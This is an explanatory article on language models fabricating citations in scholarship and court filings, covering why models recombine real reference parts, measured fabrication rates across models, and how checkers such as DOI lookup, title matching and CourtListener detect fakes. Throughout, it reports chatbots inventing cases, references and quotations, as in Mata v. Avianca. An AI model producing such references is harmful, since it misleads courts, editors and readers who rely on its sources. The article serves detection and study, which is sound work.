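# Fabricated citations in libraries, courts and journals, and how institutions catch them

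## What a fabricated citation is and how language models produce one

A fabricated citation is a reference to a book, article, archival record or court decision that does not exist as described. Such citations were rare before language models made them common, though a federal court in Puerto Rico dealt with a made-up case citation in 2009. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. When a user asks for sources, a chatbot can return perfectly formatted references that list credible authors and a real journal, but for articles that do not exist.

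The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing six non-existent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. Fabricated citations also reach librarians in requests for items nobody can find, and journal editors in reference lists. They are also called hallucinated, phantom or ghost citations.

### The parts of a citation

A citation lets a reader find the source. In most formats, several parts of the citation point to the same item, so they have to agree. A scholarly example is the citation for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, by Walters and Wilder (2023), one of the early studies of the subject. The authors, year and title identify the work. The next part gives its place of publication, which is *Scientific Reports*, volume 13, article number 14045 (many journals have a page range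 instead). The citation ends with the DOI, or digital object identifier, a registered permanent code that leads to the publication's record. Here it is 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5. The part before the slash belongs to the publisher, and in the rest s41598 stands for the journal and 023 for the year.

Court decisions have their own citation format. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University study (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), breaks down the citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the parties. "997 F.2d 762" is the reporter citation, which shows that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, a set of published law reports. The number 767 is the pincite, the page that is supposed to contain the cited point. The brackets contain the year and the court, which is a federal appeals court.

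Archives and manuscript libraries identify items by shelfmark. The British Library keeps the only manuscript of *Beowulf* under Cotton MS Vitellius A XV. Cotton is the collector Sir Robert Cotton, MS means manuscript, and Vitellius is the Roman emperor whose bust stood on top of the bookcase. A is the shelf, and XV is the volume's position on it. A DOI resolves anywhere in the world, but shelfmarks have no central registry, and readers need the holding library's catalogue to interpret them.

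### Kinds of error, from easy to hard

An entirely invented source is the easiest error to expose, because no part of the reference matches a real source. In a Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, reprint a fabricated reference from a 2025 computing education paper: "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", credited to "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly". They could find no paper with that title, and no article in the named proceedings begins on the page given. Andrew Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher and one of the co-authors who reported the reference.

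The same 2025 paper also contained a chimeric reference, one assembled from parts of real works. Its title, "Conversing with Copilot", belongs to a real article from 2023, but the reference gave the year as 2024 and listed three people who did not write it. Similarly, an attorney in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal court decision from New York. A reader who checks only the article's title or only the database number will find a real document.

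People also get the details of real sources wrong. Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten such errors in appellate briefs from before the chatbot era, including "216 F.3d 659" where the lawyer meant "276 F.3d 659". A wrong digit is therefore weak evidence that a language model produced the citation. Researchers also disagree about which errors make a citation fabricated. Walters and Wilder accept a work as real if its title and authors nearly match, and treat a wrong journal as an error, while Liu and colleagues count every mismatch between case name and reporter citation as a fabrication. A search for titles alone would not flag the "Conversing with Copilot" reference.

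False quotations and pincites take longer to find. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed a sentence about courts' inherent powers to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. The hardest problem to find is a real, correctly cited source that does not support the claim. A lawyer in another Pennsylvania case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a plaintiff must show about the content of a defamatory statement, but the opinion does not discuss this.

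The Princeton team sorts legal errors into five types, which line up with these kinds as follows.

| Kind of error | Princeton's legal type | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented source | Non-existent citation | A search of indexes or law reports |
| Chimeric reference | Case name mismatch | A search, and a comparison of every part |
| Real source, wrong details | No separate type | The same comparison |
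| False quotation or pincite | Verbatim misquote; incorrect pincite | The full text, with its original page numbers |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Content misrepresentation | The full text, and a reader who can judge it |

This calls for two checks. An existence check establishes whether the cited source exists as described, which covers invented sources, chimeric references and wrong details. A support check establishes whether a real source says what the citing text attributes to it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary for general readers, that a database lookup is enough for non-existent citations and name mismatches, while the other three legal types require access to the opinions. A genuine reference can still fail the support check, and a reference that a search does not find may be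 misspelled or missing from the index.

### Why models recombine real parts

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the program picks one of the likely ones. The training text includes reference lists, which are extremely regular. Certain surnames tend to occur near certain topics, certain journals tend to occur near those surnames, and an "s" is likely to follow "10.1038/".

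A language model usually reproduces a reference correctly if it appeared thousands of times in the training text, because the most likely token at each step is then usually the true one. If the reference appeared once or never, the model still fills in each part with likely text. Nothing in this process checks the finished reference against a catalogue. Shao (2025) argues more generally in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that some plausible falsehoods will persist as long as systems generate language by predicting the next word.

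Fabricated references fit this account well. Walters and Wilder found that only 2% of the fabricated articles in their sample named an invented journal. DOIs follow the same pattern. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to fabricated references and found that 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 led nowhere. Fabricated references also tend to use the names of well-known scientists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that real scientists credited in fabricated references had on average 69% more publications than authors in a matched sample of real references.

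The other prediction, that models fabricate fewer citations on familiar topics, also holds. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, which has a vast literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less.

Prediction alone will reproduce a reference correctly if the training text repeated it often enough. Walters and Wilder suggested that ChatGPT might also recognize bibliographic data and try to copy it exactly, because one might expect prediction alone to get every reference wrong. The familiarity results make that extra mechanism unnecessary to explain the correct references.

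The user's request also affects whether a model produces citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found that none produced formal citations unless the prompt called for them. Walters and Wilder set a minimum number of sources, as a teacher might, and so did Linardon and colleagues. A model that runs out of references that were common in its training data is then statistically likely to keep filling the list.

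### What search changes

With web search switched on, the chatbot sends queries to a search engine and adds the results to the text that the model is continuing. Once that text contains the correct title and authors, copying them becomes the most likely continuation. Errors are still possible because the model may not run a search, and because it still writes out the reference token by token. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that connecting a model to a database does not remove this last step, and the model may corrupt a correct record while transcribing it.

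Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested how accurately language models write references. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search on, the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and requested a complete reference for each. The models searched for 97% of the entries. They invented 1.8% of all fields outright, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. Accuracy per field was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for recent ones, which suggests that search does not make up for gaps in training. When a separate program fetched the official record and the model only revised its entry against it, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%.

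This was an easy test because every paper in it existed and was named in the prompt. Evidence from open-ended requests is mixed. *GhostCite* (2026) covered 13 models and reported invalid citation rates from 14% to 95%, with no consistent benefit from online search. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a service built on medical literature, were verifiable, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up.

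### How often models fabricate under test

In April 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on subjects typical of first-year university courses, then searched for all 636 cited works. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Two years later, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o had fabricated 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%. The similar rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not establish a lack of progress, because the later study's psychiatric topics were narrower than the earlier essay subjects and its sample came from only six reviews.

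The Princeton experiment is the best available comparison over time, because the prompts stayed the same. Liu and colleagues collected court filings that contained fabricated citations and worked backwards to 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt was for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation to deny a woman permission to sue without prepaying court fees. They ran the prompts on eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default for non-paying users at the time, and checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%.

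The count includes only non-existent cases and name mismatches, so the total number of errors may be higher. The study does not report whether the models could search the web. A single reversal between two models from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but it is evidence against the expectation that each release would fabricate less than the one before. GPT-4o also did much better here than in psychiatry, probably because courts cite the same leading cases repeatedly, so those citations appear many times in the training text.

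Tests of GPT-5 in medicine found rates of a similar order of magnitude. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) were fabricated and that fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that one third of references were fabricated or misrepresented, a figure that includes references that did not support the claims they were cited for. These problems appeared even when GPT-5 had answered the examination question correctly.

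Every such fabrication rate also depends on the index used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) scored the same legal texts against two versions of one national registry, built ten weeks apart. The apparent fabrication rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four systems changed.

The most informative test of late-2026 models concerns Thai statutes. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) asked 33 models 500 questions from decided cases, and excluded any citation that they could not show to be real or invented using their collection of laws. Without search, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The small open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53%. When the researchers supplied a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented few or no sections,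 including one that had invented 11.1% without it. Qwen3-8B, which never used the tool, invented 19.2%. Some of the mixed evidence on search may therefore come from models that had a search tool but did not use it.

These near-zero rates are progress, but they do not carry over to other kinds of source. A statute book has a fixed set of consecutively numbered sections, so even a wrong guess often matches one that exists. The best models were much weaker at choosing the right sections. With search on, the proprietary models scored between 0.46 and 0.66 for agreement with the sections the court had relied on, where 1 is a perfect match. Case law is harder to cite correctly. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which tested older models, 66.9% of references to precedents were false or misquoted, against 14.8% of references to laws.

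### Why a low rate can still mean more fabrications

The expected number of fabricated citations is the number of documents, times the citations in each, times the fabrication rate. More documents, or more citations in each, can therefore offset a lower rate. In Walters and Wilder's test, GPT-4's rate was about a third of GPT-3.5's, but it cited 9.9 works per paper, compared with 5.3 for GPT-3.5. The average number of fabricated references per paper fell from 2.9 to 1.8, a much smaller proportional drop than in the rate. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations into each legal document, and they expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings.

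A reader who receives one document needs to know the chance that it contains at least one fabrication. If each citation fails independently at a rate *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for a document with *n* citations. The Princeton documents averaged roughly eleven citations. A little over half of such documents would contain a fabricated case at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, and about one in eight would at a rate of 1.23%. Fabrications probably cluster in obscure subjects, which would make the true shares somewhat lower. Even low rates produce many fabrications across a whole literature. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 in four collections of papers where the rate never reached 2%.

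Genuine citations are also becoming slower to confirm, because the cases are less well known. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, making them landmarks that many lawyers would recognize. For one GPT-4o release, the median was 105 citations.

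## Checking that a cited source exists, step by step

An existence check looks for a record of the cited source and compares that record with the reference. A person can do this for a short list, but survey papers can cite hundreds of works, so researchers have written programs to do the routine part. İlter (2026) describes one such procedure in *The 17% Gap*, an audit of 50 survey papers on large language models. The first version, from January, reported that 17% of citations could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November, because the program had wrongly flagged real references as fabricated, and published a corrected algorithm.

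The program checks identifiers first, because a DOI or an arXiv number leads to a single record. (arXiv is a server where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them.) If the identifiers do not establish whether the source exists, the program searches for the title. A person checks any citations that are still unresolved.

### Extracting the reference

The program needs the title, the DOI and the arXiv number as separate pieces of text. İlter's corrected version takes them from the LaTeX source files that authors use to typeset their papers. The January version took them from finished PDFs, where text extraction often loses spaces and line breaks.

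This caused errors that looked like fabrication. In one reference, the extracted text joined the DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340 to the word "URL" and a web address. The program treated the whole string as one DOI and, when it did not resolve, recorded it as hallucinated. Other DOIs lost their endings, as in "10.48550/ar". Fragments of tables also ended up in the list as references, and no index contained them.

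The January program's one safeguard was to set aside as unreadable any citation in which spaces made up less than 10% of the characters, compared with about 15% to 18% in ordinary English text. This caught titles whose words had run together, but only after the program had extracted and tested the DOIs. Where only a PDF exists, İlter recommends reporting extraction failures separately and checking a sample of the flagged references by hand before publishing a rate.

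### Resolving the DOI and the arXiv number

If the reference has a DOI, the program looks it up in the DOI registry. If the DOI isn't there, the program marks an identifier failure and continues checking. If it is, the program compares the registered title with the cited one. A close match verifies the reference and ends the check. A very poor match means the DOI probably belongs to another work, so the program marks an identifier mismatch and continues checking. If the registry does not respond, the program adds no mark.

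Comparing the titles is essential because a working DOI may lead to a different article from the one cited. In Linardon and colleagues' experiment, most of the DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles.

A DOI that doesn't resolve is not proof of fabrication either. The digital library of the ACM, a computing society, displays some codes that begin with 10.5555 and look like DOIs. Nobody has registered them, so they never resolve, even when an author copies them correctly into a reference list.

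The arXiv step works in much the same way, except that the program compares the cited title with both the paper's first title and its latest one, and keeps the higher score. It does this because authors can rename a paper when they upload a revision.

### Measuring how similar two titles are

Cited titles often differ from registered ones by a hyphen, a typing error or a British spelling, so the program cannot insist on identical text. It uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives the similarity ratio:

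similarity = 100 × (1 − distance ÷ length of the longer title)

The distance between the titles "Deep Learning" and "Deep Reasoning" is 3, because turning the first into the second requires changing the L to R, changing the r to s and inserting an o. The longer title has 14 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 100 × (1 − 3/14), or 78.6%. The misspelling "Deep Lerning" is one insertion away from "Deep Learning", which has 13 characters, so their similarity is 92.3%.

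İlter uses two thresholds. If a pair of titles scores 85% or more, the program treats them as the same. This allows up to nine edits in a 60-character title, which is enough for most typing errors and differences in punctuation. If the score is below 50%, more than half of the longer title would have to change, and the program treats the titles as different. Scores in between are ambiguous. For example, "Deep Reasoning" is spelled much like "Deep Learning" but names another subject.

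İlter originally chose these values with a hand-checked sample of 100 citations, weighing the real works the program would reject against the false ones it would accept. Raising the upper threshold would send more real references to a person because of trivial differences, while lowering it would make the program accept more altered titles.

The ratio measures spelling, so it also gives some correct citations low scores. If an author shortens "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" to "Self-Refine", the program deletes 41 of 52 characters and the score is 21%. İlter's program adds safeguards to the plain ratio, but no single threshold can reliably separate a missing subtitle from a different title, because both can produce the same score.

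### Searching the indexes

If the program cannot verify a reference by its identifiers, it searches for the title in two bibliographic indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex. Crossref holds the records that publishers supply when they register DOIs, and OpenAlex combines Crossref with arXiv, PubMed and other collections. The program scores how closely each result matches the cited title, keeps the best score and assigns one of seven outcomes.

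| Outcome | When the program assigns it |
|---|---|
| Verified | A record's title scores at least 85%, and the DOI raised no problem |
| Metadata error | A record's title scores at least 85%, but the cited DOI failed or belongs to another work |
| Identifier mismatch | The DOI belongs to another work, and no title reaches 85% |
| Grey literature | No title reaches 85%, and the reference is to a web page, software or a dataset |
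| Partial match | The best title scores from 50% to just under 85% |
| Not checked | No title reaches 50%, and at least one lookup failed |
| Not found | No title reaches 50%, and every lookup worked |

The program applies the last five in the order shown, so a web page never counts as "not found". This makes sense because Crossref and OpenAlex mainly cover scholarly publications.

### Why "not found" and "not checked" are different outcomes

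"Not found" means that the indexes responded but had no similar title, so the work may be fabricated, badly misspelled or missing from those indexes. "Not checked" means that the search wasn't completed, which is no reason to suspect the reference.

Failed lookups are common because indexes limit automated queries. During a later round of searches in İlter's audit, the computer science index DBLP was unusable and arXiv's title search stopped partway through. Suppose a program checking 300 references loses its connection to an index after the first 200. If it treats every failed lookup as a missing work, it may flag many of the last 100 as possible fabrications even if all are real.

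A program can repeat a failed lookup later, but a person has to search elsewhere for a work that the indexes do not contain. İlter's algorithm therefore assigns "not found" only if every lookup ran without error, although a single good match is enough to verify a reference.

Some procedures don't distinguish between a source that wasn't found and a search that couldn't be run. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) propose that dissertation examiners paste references into an ordinary chatbot with instructions to search the indexes. Their sample prompt allows only two answers, "EXISTS" and "NOT FOUND", and neither is correct if the chatbot could not reach an index. Ali and Elawady reduce the possible harm by sending every failed reference to manual review instead of rejecting it, since gaps in the indexes and odd formatting can make real works fail.

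### Comparing authors and passing the rest to a person

A carelessly copied reference and a chimeric one can both have a title similar to that of a real work, so İlter also compared authors when sorting the unsettled references for manual review. A reference with a similar title and matching authors is probably a real work with a variant title, but one whose authors differ is suspect.

This comparison depends on the title search finding the right work. In İlter's audit, only two of the chimeric references were in the group with similar titles and different authors, while five were "not found" because their altered titles didn't lead to the real work.

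A wrong author name can also have an innocent explanation, so it doesn't prove on its own that a reference was fabricated. One survey credited "The promise and peril of generative AI", a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden, to "Jo, A.". İlter noticed that the feature's illustrator was Paweł Jońca. The wrong name had probably come from automatically collected metadata, so İlter did not count the reference as fabricated.

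Manual review also has limits. İlter reached 326 verdicts, but based 280 of them on the record the program had found and on general bibliographic knowledge, without a separate search. Nobody independently checked the verdicts.

### Two false references, followed through the algorithm

One chimeric reference in the audit combined REPE, the acronym of a real contribution to AI research, with a title, authors, a venue and an identifier that were each plausible but did not belong together. Readers who recognize the acronym and the venue have little reason to doubt such a reference, especially if its DOI begins with the right publisher's prefix.

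The program extracts a reference like this easily because it is well formed. It then looks up the whole DOI, so the correct prefix does not help the reference pass. The program reports an identifier failure if nobody registered the DOI, or a mismatch if it belongs to an unrelated paper. Any arXiv number must also lead to a matching title.

The title search then gives the real work a low score, because only the four-character acronym matches. If no title reaches 50%, the result is "not found", or "identifier mismatch" if the DOI belongs to another paper. Without a matching record, the program has no authors to compare. A person has to search for the acronym, find the real work and see that the other details do not fit.

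The other reference distorts *Self-Refine* (2023), a paper on a method in which a language model drafts an answer, comments on the draft and revises it. The false entry carried the paper's correct arXiv number. İlter's January program would have passed the entry once it extracted that number, because that version gave a score of 100% to any arXiv number that resolved, without checking the title.

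The November algorithm compares the titles, so the result depends on how much the false title differs from the real one. The real title has 52 characters, so a false title of the same length can contain seven edits and still reach 85%. Ending the title in "with Human Feedback" instead of "with Self-Feedback" would take six edits and score 88.7%. On the plain ratio, the program would verify the entry and stop without comparing the authors, even though the false title describes a different method.

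A title with more changes fails the arXiv step and goes to the index search. The search may well find the real paper again, but as a partial match, which looks like a small copying mistake. Comparing the authors is then the best way to tell a fabricated citation from a copying mistake. İlter concludes that neither title similarity nor author comparison is enough on its own, and that a checker should report its evidence and uncertainty instead of a single pass or fail.

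### Looking up a court decision

Court decisions are easier to look up because the reporter citation already works as an identifier. The main free tool in the United States is CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. In *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, Lissner (2024) announced an API (an interface that other programs can query) that checks every case citation in a document. The database had nearly ten million citations at launch, and Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* now lists 18,119,492.

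The service first finds the citations in the text using Eyecite, a program that Free Law Project developed with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab after analyzing more than 50 million citations. In a sentence about *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, Eyecite picks out "576 US 644" and records where it starts and ends. It then corrects the reporter's abbreviation to "U.S.", which stands for United States Reports. Finally, the service looks up volume 576, page 644, and returns the matching decision and a status code.

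| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | CourtListener has a match | 576 U.S. 644, *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| 300 | More than one decision matches | 1 H. 150 |
| 400 | No such reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | The citation has a valid form, but there is no match | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | The request is over the limit | The 251st citation in a request |

The abbreviation "H." can mean Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. Two of these have a case at volume 1, page 150, so the service returns both cases.

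In CourtListener's results, code 404 means "not found" and 429 means "not checked". The service handles up to 250 citations and 64,000 characters (about 50 pages) per request, and users have to send any remaining citations in another request. A 404 means only that CourtListener has no match, so it does not prove fabrication. The database is now almost twice its original size, so some citations that failed in 2024 may succeed today.

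People without programming skills can use a web page called Citation Lookup, which checks one citation at a time. Hicks (2026) warns in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that if a user pastes in a longer passage, the page looks up only the first citation. Neither version covers statutes or law journals.

#### When the citation leads to a different case

A successful lookup shows only that some decision has that volume and page. The user still has to compare the case names, just as İlter's program compares the titles behind a DOI. The fabricated decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* show why this comparison is necessary. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge Castel traced where many of their citations led.

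The fabricated decision "Petersen v. Iran Air" was cited as 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, which is the reporter citation for *United States v. ISS Marine Services*. A lookup by volume and page would therefore find a real case, and only the name would reveal the problem. The court docket number given for "Petersen" belonged to *Cummins-Allison Corp. v. Kappos*, and the Lexis database number belonged to *United States v. Baker*.

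Other citations from the same affair would produce different results. The "Varghese" decision supposedly began at 925 F.3d 1339, but that page falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins at page 1291. A database that indexes decisions by their first page would return no match, while a reader with the printed volume would find the middle of another case there. The citation for "Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines" leads to a page with two brief orders, so a lookup could return several unrelated decisions.

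Searching by name alone would not have been enough either. "Varghese" cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 F.3d 1237. The Supreme Court did decide a case with that name, but it is at 516 U.S. 217 and does not discuss the bankruptcy question "Varghese" cited it for. Page 1237 of the Federal Reporter volume is part of a case about the Miccosukee Tribe. Because the name and the reporter citation each lead to a real decision, a checker can find the error only by comparing the two results.

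Programs can compare names automatically, but lawyers often abbreviate them. Legal Tech Monitor's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a commercial checker that marked a real citation as invalid because the brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the database had "United States Department of Justice", which made the names only 71.7% similar. The reviewer preferred a false warning to a missed fabrication. Expanding standard abbreviations before comparing names would avoid many such warnings without lowering the similarity threshold.

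### How CheckIfExist and citecheck differ

Two open-source tools apply the same ideas to scholarly references, but with different priorities. CheckIfExist is a web page where people can paste in references and see a result within seconds. According to Abbonato (2026), it takes the top three results from Crossref and scores them with the Levenshtein ratio, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. If the best score is below 70 or any detail looks wrong, it also queries OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, an index run by the Allen Institute for AI.

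CheckIfExist includes the author comparison in its score. When the titles are more than 80% similar but the authors are less than 90% similar, it lowers the title score by half the difference between the author similarity and 100%. A perfect title with entirely wrong authors drops from 100 to 50, before further penalties for each specific problem. This helps catch chimeric references that keep a real title. It would help less with the REPE reference, whose altered title might not lead to the real work.

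The published pseudocode confirms an author only if all three indexes list that person, so it would wrongly mark all of a real paper's authors as potentially fabricated if one index lacked the paper. Abbonato's text describes a milder rule, which flags only names found in one index or none. The pseudocode also lacks a separate outcome for a failed query.

citecheck is designed to correct a manuscript as well as check it. Lee (2026), in *citecheck*, describes a program that AI assistants can call while they edit a paper. It finds the manuscript in a project folder, extracts the references and queries several indexes at once, which can include PubMed, Crossref, arXiv and Semantic Scholar. If the evidence is weak, it rephrases the search and tries again, up to three passes in all. It also recognizes that a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article may be versions of one work, and prefers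 the journal version when it can link them.

A tool that corrects references, rather than only checking them, could replace a correct reference with a plausible but wrong match. citecheck therefore separates checking from rewriting and previews changes before making them. It blocks replacements that it classes as unsafe, such as those where the preprint and the published version conflict. It also counts "not checked" entries separately from "unresolved" ones and records why a query failed, such as a rate limit or a broken connection. Lee's 47 automated tests cover this behavior but do not measure how accurately citecheck identifies fabricated references in real manuscripts.

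## How often checkers raise false alarms or miss fakes

İlter's audit of 50 survey papers raised false alarms about real sources and missed fabricated ones. The January 2026 version reported that 17.0% of the citations led nowhere. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, rechecked the same papers and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations that the January program had flagged was fabricated.

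### How 17% became 0.14%

The correction began when a reader asked how the 17.0% related to the audit's breakdown of failures. The 17.0% counted all 939 flags, but 737 of them (78.5%) were parsing failures, where the program could not interpret the extracted text. Another 154 were supposedly hallucinated identifiers, and only 48 were "pure hallucinations".

Most of the 154 identifiers failed because of the pattern the program used to recognize DOIs. It accepted "10.", four to nine digits, a slash, and then any run of letters, digits and certain punctuation marks, including dots, colons and slashes. In 116 cases, PDF extraction had lost the space after a DOI, so the pattern also captured the text that followed. In another 33, the identifier had lost its ending. The other five looked like complete arXiv DOIs. The corrected program cuts off anything beginning with "URL" or "http" and rejects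 identifiers with fewer than three characters after the slash.

İlter then traced the 939 flags back to the authors' source files. Of these, 208 had no matching reference, probably because the January program had treated pieces of tables, captions and broken lines as citations. The other 731 matched a reference, and the corrected program verified 652 of those automatically. Another 42 were real works with a faulty identifier, web pages and similar material, or references that the program could not check. İlter reviewed the last 37 by hand and found no fabrications.

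The January program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, so its 5,514 citations came from only 34. This did not inflate the 17.0%, but the 16 missing papers contained nine of the 13 fabrications and 3,079 references, a third of the total. The other four fabrications were in a paper from which the program did extract citations, but İlter could not match any of those citations to the fabrications.

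Two further errors affected how İlter interpreted the result. The January version said the papers covered 16 months and read the flat trend as a stable "equilibrium of decay", but their authors had submitted all 50 within about four and a half months. The averages per paper counted the 16 unread papers as having no phantom citations, and İlter could not reproduce these averages from the archived data. İlter withdrew both claims, along with the argument that 17.0% was a lower bound.

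### What the corrected program still missed

The November program verified 8,645 of the 9,012 references automatically. It reported 49 as possible fabrications, because the title search found nothing similar or the identifier belonged to another work. Five of the 49 were fabrications. The program missed the other eight fabrications, which it classed as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

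The program caught 38% of the fabrications, and about 10% of its flags were correct. Its false alarm rate was still only 0.5%, because the 44 false alarms came from almost 9,000 references that were not fabricated.

İlter found the remaining eight by also reviewing all 277 partial matches. That brought the manual review to 326 references, or 25 for every fabrication found. Most of the others were real works, including 19 that the indexes lacked, and 79 were items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses.

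The true number of fabrications could be somewhat higher. İlter could not determine whether four references were fabricated, and if all four were, the rate would be 0.19%. The manual review also left out the 8,645 references that the program had verified, so it would have missed any fabrication whose title was close enough to a real one to pass the program's check.

The rate is also weak evidence about other papers, because two of the surveys contained 11 of the 13 fabrications and 46 contained none. İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%, but the formula treats each reference as independent, so the interval is too narrow for fabrications this clustered.

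### Why most flags are wrong when fabrications are rare

A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because real references vastly outnumber fabricated ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

share correct = s·p ÷ (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here *p* is the proportion of all references that are fabricated, *s* is the proportion of fabricated references that the checker flags, and *f* is the proportion of real references that it flags. The numerator, *s·p*, is the proportion of all references that are correctly flagged, and *f*·(1 − *p*) is the proportion that are false alarms. Researchers usually call *s* recall, *f* the false positive rate and the result precision.

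Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers with 40 references each, and 0.2% of the references are fabricated, close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biology preprints. That makes 80 fabricated references and 39,920 real ones. The table shows the results for a checker that catches 95% of the fabrications.

| | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 76 | 76 |
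| False alarms | 399 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 79% |
| Fabrications missed | 4 | 4 |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, a person has to examine 475 flagged references to confirm 76 of the 80 fabrications. A more sensitive checker that caught all 80 would raise the share of correct flags only from 16% to 17%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. In this example, correct flags outnumber false alarms only if the false alarm rate is below about 0.19%.

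A checker can do well in a test and badly in practice because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of fabrications than real reference lists do. By the same formula, if half the references in a test were fabricated, 99% of this checker's flags would be correct, even with the 1% false alarm rate. It is better to take *s* and *f* from the test and combine them with a realistic value of *p*.

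### How scholarly checkers compare

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five free tools in July. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found 33 with problems and 71 without, and then ran each tool on the same references.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
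| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the real ones. If 0.2% of references were fabricated, about one in 260 of its flags would be correct. HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the real ones, so its flags were no better than chance in this sample.

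The sample is too small to rank the tools reliably, and one document contained 26 of the 33 problems. The problems also included wrong venues and DOIs that did not resolve, so a tool could score well without being good at finding invented works. Badalova and Mayr list gaps in the databases, limits on automated queries and PDF extraction among the common causes of error. İlter had also found that PDF extraction caused errors.

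A larger test uses 3,356 citations from real documents, 467 labelled fake and 2,889 labelled real. The CiteAudit team, which built a checker of the same name, assembled the set and published the first results. In October, *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) added its own checker to the comparison. The last column below applies the formula, assuming that 0.2% of references are fabricated.

| Checker | Fakes caught | Real citations flagged | Share of flags correct at 0.2% |
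|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial service | 72% | 47% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted directly | 78% | 48% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted directly | 75% | 14% | 1.0% |
| CiteAudit, using Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| CiteAnchor, using GPT-5.6 Luna | 81% | 1.9% | 8.0% |

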